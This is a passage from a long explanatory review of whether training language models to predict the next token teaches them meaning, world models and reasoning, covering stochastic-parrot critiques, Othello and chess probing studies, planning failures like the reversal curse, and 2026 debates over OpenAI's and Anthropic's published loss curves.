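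In this story, reproducing B's messages well enough requires a grasp of meaning. Bender and Koller use a version of the counting argument. They argue that people always have new things to say, so an octopus that didn't grasp meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. They accept something close to the requirement claim, but they deny the learning claim at any scale because more text is only more form.

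The best reply is that text contains a lot about how things in the world are related. The octopus has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has read about knots, levers, fruit and bear attacks. It may never have seen a coconut, but it can learn from text that coconuts are hard, heavy and roughly round, and that a stretched rope stores energy. It needs these relations to predict sensible advice about a catapult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's counterargument that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. This is a serious objection to the idea that text teaches what "coconut" refers to, but a much weaker one to the idea that text teaches reasoning, because a model can work out who is shortest without ever having seen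 a tall person.

Bender and Koller come close to conceding this for programming languages. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and has to run a program. They say it couldn't, because it has never seen what programs output. They acknowledge that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, but reply that a human developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret these tests. But next-token prediction already trains a model on them, since the expected output is part of the text and a model that can work it out has a lower loss.

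Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times and never got the right answer. They suggested that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Four years later, the smaller of Ruis and colleagues' models solved at least 80% of its two-step sums. That model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token prediction, but Bender and Koller could argue that curated questions and answers supply more than form.

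Other successes are harder to count as evidence for or against their theory. They say that accurate translation by a model trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that translation doesn't require understanding. If any success can count as evidence that the task didn't require understanding, then no performance on text could refute the theory.

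### "Just a next-token predictor"

A year after the octopus paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the objection its most famous name, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about harms such as bias. They also argue, with good support, that people naturally imagine an author with something to say, so fluent text seems meaningful even if nobody meant anything by it. In one case they mention, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them".

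The paper also claims that generated text can't reflect any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This doesn't follow, because a network can learn to track things that its data never label, such as whether a quotation is still open. Whether networks also form models of the world is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in small networks trained on games and maps.

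Philosophers have also questioned the paper's view of meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) uses Saul Kripke's distinction between what words mean in a language and what a speaker means by them. If a chatbot prints "The museum closes at five", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and may be false, whether or not anyone intended to say it. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that the critics demand "grounded meaning" only because their theories of language require it. It still calls models imperfect tools because they model only language.

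The claim about stitching is easier to test. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose rules conflict with familiar word patterns, and asked models to follow the rules without seeing any examples. A model that relied only on which words usually appear together should have drifted back towards ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama base model, the nearest of the five to pure next-token prediction, showed weaker effects. Zimmerman and colleagues call the results evidence of abstraction but do not claim that they show reasoning, and they note that familiar wording still strongly influenced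 the outputs.

A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London asked models to find the rule behind a sequence and predict how it continues. In an interview with Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, Zenil said that the models did badly as the problems became more complex, and concluded that they were patching together things they had seen before. He also said that they sometimes go beyond pattern matching and can do some very basic abstract reasoning. The decline with complexity is weak evidence of patching, though, because a system that reasons with limited memory would get worse too, as people do.

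People disagree partly about what "stochastic parrot" means. A commenter on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* doubts that the 2021 paper ever equated models with simple tables of word sequences, and reads it as saying only that a model with no training beyond pretraining predicts each token from the preceding context. That is true, but it describes the model's task and leaves open how the network does it. A network that solved the murder to predict the culprit's name would also be predicting a token from its context.

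The phrase "stochastic parrot" fits today's chatbots less well. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose argument is summarized in the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*, points out that it leaves out the training after pretraining. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models that reason in writing, even if they may not fully understand the concepts they use. But Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes language models among machines that generate synthetic media.

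In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models, which he had set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had proved it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) responded with *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He meant "stochastic parrots" as a joke, but many readers took it seriously. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean rejects a proof if a single step fails, so text that merely sounds like mathematics would not have passed. Aaronson is betting that the proof will stand, since nobody has yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. This makes "haphazard stitching" a poor description of the best current systems. It is much weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because reinforcement learning also shaped those systems.

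## Does training to predict recover the process behind the data?

Researchers study what prediction alone teaches by training small networks only to predict the next token in data from a process they fully understand, such as a board game. They then look inside the networks for a world model, an internal representation of the process's state and rules. They can't do this check on ordinary text because nobody can write down the process that produced it.

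### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares several places away, so you have to follow the whole game to know who holds a square.

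In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, with one token per move. The network started with random parameters, and the data contained no description of the board, the two colours or the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

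Memorization can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the team trained another network without any games that start with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Only 0.02% of that network's predicted moves were illegal.

The team then looked for the board with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. After each move, the probe used the activity of one layer to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. A powerful enough probe can compute some of this itself, so the team trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. That probe got about 26% wrong, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

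Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network and watched its predictions:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc.
2. They adjusted the internal activity in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. The list of moves stayed the same.
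3. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly correct it.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

After the edit, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where it cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Statistics about which moves tend to follow which would not help there, because those boards cannot occur in training. This is strong evidence that the network computes the state of the board and uses it to choose moves.

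Simpler probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, had errors above 20% in this first study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. This lets the network use the same computation for both players. A simple probe that looked for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

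Their study also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrives at the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board is complete. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

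The result isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Their method needs no labelled boards.

### Human games and the people who play them

Random games are unusual training data, and Li and colleagues had less success with games played by people. A network they trained on championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe gave the wrong state for 9.4% of squares. But they had only about 140,000 of these games, so the problem might have been too little data.

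Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this by training a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The network read the games one character at a time, in the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. All 100 of its sampled games differed from every training game by the tenth turn. A simple probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from the network's internal activations, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

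Karvonen also edited the network's internal activity to delete a piece it was about to move, leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. It wasn't perfectly clean, because deleting one pawn also made the others less distinct.

Strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position, so a model predicting human games can also lower its loss by estimating how good the players are. Karvonen found that a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Adding a vector representing high skill to the trained network's internal activity raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

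A possible explanation is that a game with a senseless opening looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. If so, its bad moves don't show that it can't find better ones. nostalgebraist makes the same point about base models. But estimating a player's rating is much simpler than tracking what a character in a story believes.

### Tracking a state that nobody can see

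You can work out exactly where the pieces are from the moves of a chess game, but readers of ordinary text usually have to keep several possibilities in mind until they have read enough to know which is right. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks also learn to keep track of several possibilities, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

Consider a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. Their belief is a list $\eta$ of three probabilities, one for each step, and each new token $x$ changes it by Bayes' rule:

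$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

$T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of printing $x$ and moving from each step to each other step. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reader starts with 1/3 on each step and sees a 1. The step that always prints 1 is twice as likely to produce it as the random step, which prints 1 half the time, so the reader should now put 2/3 on the 1 having come from the step that always prints 1 and 1/3 on it having come from the random step. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, and the next token must be 0.

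An ideal predictor has to keep more information than the probabilities for the next token. After both "01" and "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence was "01", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if it was "10". A predictor that kept only the next-token probabilities would treat the two cases the same, and so would predict that later digit less accurately.

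Shai and colleagues trained small networks on processes of this kind. For one process with three hidden states, the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The team used linear regression to look for those beliefs in the network's activity and found the same fractal. Regression can sometimes produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

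They also used a process that prints two random digits and then a third that depends on both. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between the next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$).

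Next-token prediction can teach a network something close to ideal inference, at least when all the training data come from a single process with only a few hidden states.

### Why predictors compute things they don't need yet

Networks keep information that the next token doesn't depend on, partly because training also uses errors on later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this pre-caching and proves that it is one of three parts that add up to the whole training update. The second, the direct part, comes from the error on the very next token. The third, circuit sharing, arises because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned at positions where it helps also runs at positions where it isn't useful.

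To see how much pre-caching (computing information now that will help predict later tokens) matters, researchers trained small models on children's stories and blocked the training signal from later tokens. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as before, so models seem to need pre-caching for something other than simple grammar.

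The same analysis explains why Othello-GPT represents the board, but some squares less accurately than others. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal. In the version that Rofin and colleagues trained, probes read these squares more accurately than the irrelevant ones at every layer. For the irrelevant squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero but the other two were positive, so the network still learns them, though less reliably.

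### Good directions from an impossible map

A model with an incomplete world model can do very well on next-token tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will still choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

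Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the right next tokens in every situation has recovered all the rules. But being right nearly every time guarantees very little, because two situations may allow the same next tokens and differ only much later. They therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other.

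They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections in the data. Nearly 100% of the networks' turns were valid, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the taxi's location. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

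The same tests showed that a network trained on random Othello games had recovered the rules and one trained on championship games had not. Experts play only a small share of the legal moves, so their games provide less evidence of what the rules allow. Shortest routes through a city are similarly limited as training data because they include few of the side streets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a network on simulated planets that obey Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force of gravity on a planet. If the network had already represented orbits in Newton's terms, these examples should have been enough for it to predict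 forces well, but its predictions were poor. The formulas that best fitted those predictions were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This is weaker evidence against the learning claim than it looks. As the study notes, Kepler could predict orbits almost perfectly from their geometry, long before Newton explained them. The network wasn't trained to predict forces, so it could reach a low loss without representing them. The study does refute the stronger idea that accurate prediction must lead to the deepest explanation of the data. Text differs in one respect, because it includes physics textbooks, and a model that predicts those has to predict statements of the law of gravitation.

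Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The networks tended instead to group positions that allow the same next moves. This agrees with what Rofin and colleagues found about the direct signal, which rewards only the distinctions that matter for the next token.

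### Facts that work in only one direction

A language model that has learned "Tom's parent is Mary" may be unable to say who Mary's child is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. A person who understands the sentence doesn't need to learn separately that Mary's child is Tom.

The training loss helps explain the failure. Training on "Tom's parent is Mary" makes "Mary" more likely after "Tom's parent is", but it doesn't directly make "Tom" more likely after "Mary's child is". That happens only if the network stores the fact in a form that works in both directions, and storing it that way doesn't help predict the original sentence.

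Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, reproduced the problem in artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered states. In one of them, the actions "left" and "right" undo each other, so if going left from state 1 leads to state 2, going right from state 2 leads back to state 1. They trained networks on short paths that together covered 95% of the steps, then tested them on the remaining 5%, all of which followed from the steps in the training data. The networks learned every step they were trained on but almost none of the implied ones. A network with 17 times as many parameters did no better, and larger worlds and longer training didn't help either.

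The training paths had listed every state. Detkov and Thomson then hid the middle state from the input in the same paths, so the network had to work out where two actions in a row would lead. Accuracy on the implied steps rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule. Seeing the middle state had allowed the network to learn each step as a separate fact, and hiding it made a shared rule more useful. But the networks still failed to learn some rules. None learned, for example, that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

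The researchers then moved to language and fine-tuned pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. One set of sentences named everyone, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". With the first wording, the models got about 1% of implied facts right. With the second, they got 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors. Both versions used next-token prediction, so it was the wording of the training text that made the difference. (The grandparent result partly reflects how close "parent's parent" is to "grandparent". When the researchers removed such hints from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.)

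Neither wording solved the original problem of parents and children. A parent may have several children, so the reversed question can have more than one correct answer. In artificial family trees, hiding the middle person gave 99% accuracy when every parent had exactly one child, but 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child.

Longer chains of inference were harder too. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, a network trained on two-action paths recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% of those requiring one more round of inference and 15% of those requiring two more. Training on four-action paths raised recovery of the facts requiring one more round from 49% to 95%.

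### When the correct answer hides the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task that looks trivial but that next-token training fails to teach, described in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The input lists, in random order, the links that form several paths, which share only their starting point. It also includes a goal at the end of one path, and the network has to write out the route there. If the paths are 3→8→5→1 and 3→6→2→9, and the goal is 9, the answer is "3, 6, 2, 9". The only decision is whether to go to 8 or 6 first, and the easy way to make it is to work backwards from 9.

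During training, however, the network receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict the 2, it already has "3, 6" and only needs to find the link that starts with 6. This shortcut works for every token after the first decision, and the network learns it quickly. From then on, it can learn the backward search only from the first decision.

Predicting one token gives the network little to learn from here, because a partly correct search doesn't lower the loss. In Sutskever's detective example, a reader who narrowed six suspects down to three already had a lower loss, but in this task a network that gets any step wrong can only guess. If there were ten possible operations for each of five steps, training might have to find one combination out of 100,000 without any sign that it was getting closer.

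The networks reached perfect accuracy on 200,000 training examples. On new examples of the same shape, they chose the right path no more often than chance, or 1 time in $d$ when there were $d$ paths. This happened with transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, a different kind of network. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the failure occurs even with only two paths of five points each.

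This differs from the common criticism that a model's small errors add up. If a model gets 1% of tokens wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. A program that checks the answer and goes back might fix such mistakes, but it couldn't fix a model that never learned which first step is right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two partial remedies. If the network writes the path in reverse, starting from the goal, each step is a simple look-up and it learns the task easily. They also tried replacing the visible part of the answer with blanks, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the list of links. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but it usually made the task too hard for the networks to learn even the training examples. The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that the same problem arises in story writing, because an author may need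 to plan a later revelation before writing the opening.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that networks fail at the original task because it offers no easier problems to learn from, not because they are trained by next-token prediction. With minor changes to the training, networks can learn small versions of the task by next-token prediction. The changes include hiding random parts of the answer, mixing paths of different lengths, choosing goals partway along a path, and using branching trees in place of simple paths. All of them let the network train on shorter searches. However, none kept working as the graphs grew, which weakens the argument.

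Ordinary text probably lies between the two. It contains problems of every length, which should help. But people tend to publish the finished answer and leave out the search that led to it. For example, a proof may begin with the right substitution but omit how anyone thought of it.

### When a rule beats a shortcut

These results support the learning claim for some processes and not for others. The outcome depends partly on how much of the data a shortcut can predict. In the middle of an Othello game, no shortcut seems to identify the legal moves, so keeping track of the board helps predict almost every token. In the path-finding task, a single look-up is enough to predict every token except the one that requires a search.

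The variety of the training data matters too, because a shortcut that works on expert games or shortest routes may fail on random ones. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the shortcut they describe would fit even an infinite supply of training examples.

The design of the network also affects which rules are easy to learn. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning problems. Each action is possible only under certain conditions and changes some conditions for later actions. To tell whether an action is possible, you have to find the most recent action that affected each of its conditions. A standard transformer failed on sequences longer than those in its training, but a version whose attention favours the most recent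 match generalized well. The researchers also extracted explicit rules from trained networks, and an ordinary planning program could use these rules to solve problems with new starting points and goals. However, the training data included sequences labelled as impossible, and ordinary text rarely includes such labels.

Developers can also extend the training objective beyond the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so training does little to make it keep a compact summary of the past. Their method, NextLat, adds a small helper network during training. The helper predicts the main network's next internal state from the current one and the next token. Its errors are added to the loss, so training favours internal states that change predictably.

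Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network does both kinds of prediction perfectly, its internal state must contain everything in the past that bears on the future. One could read the next-token probabilities from the state, use the helper to update the state, and repeat to the end of the text without consulting the earlier tokens. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't guarantee such a state. This is compatible with what Shai and colleagues found, because the theorem concerns the network's final layer. In their process with 36 beliefs, the final layer did not contain the full belief, and they could recover it only by combining all the layers.

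NextLat improved on standard training in tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language. The model doesn't need the helper after training, so it can run like a model trained the standard way. But a good world model in a network trained with NextLat would be weaker evidence about what next-token prediction achieves on its own, because the added objective directly rewards a compact summary of the past.

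## Do models that predict better also reason better?

The argument from prediction implies that models with a lower loss reason better. Researchers can compare many models to see whether ability rises as loss falls, though they can't check this on ordinary text the way they do with Othello.

### Compression and test scores

Huang, Zhang, Shan and He made the best-known comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character 31 public models from many developers needed to encode text that was too recent to be in their training data. The text came from web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and they compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, scores rose nearly in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would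 be an exact straight line.

The mathematics result is the most relevant to reasoning. Models that better predicted research papers also solved more school math problems, even though the two kinds of text look quite different.

The study covers only base models, because fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities so that they no longer describe text in general. It also warns that the straight line may not extend to models too weak to show any of the tested abilities. A correlation across models can't show that better prediction caused better reasoning. Larger models with more training data tend to be better at everything, so the two skills could improve together even if neither depended on the other.

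The tests may also resemble the training text. If a model had matched its training text $P$ perfectly, its average loss on test text $Q$ would be

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

where $H(Q)$ is the lowest loss possible on the test and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra cost of expecting $P$ when the text comes from $Q$. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that when high test scores accompany a low training loss, this extra cost must be small, so the tests are statistically close to what the models have already read. That weakens the claim that high scores show general intelligence. It matters less for reasoning, since a problem can be familiar in style and still need working out. Ruis and colleagues found that models answered simple mathematics problems by using a familiar method, without retrieving the answers.

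### A smooth curve made of separate skills

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta. Each piece lowers the loss only on the tokens where it is useful, and the network learns the most frequently used pieces first.

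Suppose that each skill saves the same number of bits whenever a token calls for it, and that the $k$-th most common skill is useful on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Once the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, the same kind of curve researchers see when they train larger models, even though the network either has each skill or doesn't. The power law also implies that later skills bring very small gains. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving the remaining avoidable loss takes about a thousand times as many skills ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

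Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. The first part of each input specified which problem to solve, and each problem was to determine whether a certain few of the remaining digits contained an odd number of 1s. Knowing all but one of those digits doesn't help. Some problems appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each problem abruptly, usually the common ones first, while their average loss fell smoothly.

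The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of public models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply from one size to the next, but on many others it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens by how training on them would change the network's parameters, and found groups that each seemed to reflect a single skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes roughly followed a power law, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

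If the model is right, there is less reason to worry that reasoning would never be worth learning. A network will eventually have learned most of grammar and spelling, leaving room for it to learn rarer skills. But the order in which networks learn skills doesn't depend only on how often each skill is useful. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, every training example required a search, and the networks still didn't learn to search.

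### OpenAI publishes its loss

Frontier developers rarely disclose their loss figures, but in November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, and he proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, which were measured on OpenAI's held-out code.

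The chart uses natural logarithms, according to Raschka, so a model that gave every true token a probability of $e^{-L}$ would have a log-perplexity of $L$. The second column of the table shows this probability.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
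| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

Such different abilities are oddly close together on this scale, but the differences add up over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 1,000-token program $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$, times more probable.

The mathematics is the most striking result in the table, but a base model's loss alone can't explain it. The model that proved new results had also been through post-training, and the 0.76 applies only to the model before that training.

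At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data to estimate how fast the loss had been falling. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Falling from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of drawing the lines give ratios from four to ten.

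Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, collected several doubts about the curve. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would have the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, the equivalent of more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The change could therefore have hidden some improvement after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

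OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Using the same code for every model removes one source of error, because an unusually easy passage would lower all the scores. The comparison would still be skewed if the sample happened to suit the newer models.

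Even if the sudden fall is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then quickly caught up on the improvements it had missed. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. Anthropic's loss gives it some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

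### The same loss, different abilities

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough estimate of the least it will be able to do after post-training, but not the most.

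Kaplan's figures fit the idea that better prediction brings more ability when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had been through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and GPT-4.5, whose loss was about 0.028 lower, scored 10 points higher. This is only one pair of models, and their post-training surely differed in other ways. The strongest apparent counterexample is that GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite having a lower loss, but o3 had been through the reinforcement learning that GPT-4.5 lacked.

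Mowshowitz notes that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet AI abilities began improving faster during that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* traces the faster progress among the most capable models to OpenAI, whose models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's rate also doubled, but not until late 2025.

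Then in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index showed a matching change. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich think this may be because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's summary of their note. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss barely moves. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from using tokens better and its later progress more from pretraining, test scores could rise steadily throughout.

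This is plausible because the loss depends on one prediction at a time. A model that spends 5,000 tokens trying different approaches to a problem may find an answer it couldn't have given immediately. But Pachocki notes that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so a model could get much better at this kind of work without any visible change in the loss. Loss is probably a better guide to what a network can do before it writes anything than to what it can do with a long chain of thought.

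The most useful estimate of how much the loss leaves out comes from models whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's loss on text from after its training, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

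$$\text{ability} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

Ability here means the finished model's score on the Epoch index. The formula fits well ($R^2 = 0.90$). Among models whose base versions predict equally well, ability rose by $c = 6.9$ points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%.

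The formula measures associations, so it doesn't show that prediction accounts for the other half. A model with a lower loss may also have had more money spent on its post-training. "Release date" stands for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including midtraining on examples of written-out reasoning, which is itself next-token prediction. Such examples could improve reasoning without lowering the loss on ordinary text much. Ivanov also warns that the result may not hold for the closed frontier models.

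One criticism of OpenAI's curve is that it measures prediction on code. Newer models train on more code, so this might make them look better at prediction in general than they are. In one check, Ivanov tried web text, code and a mixture of other sources, and the choice made little difference to the result, at least among open models.

### People are worse at the training task

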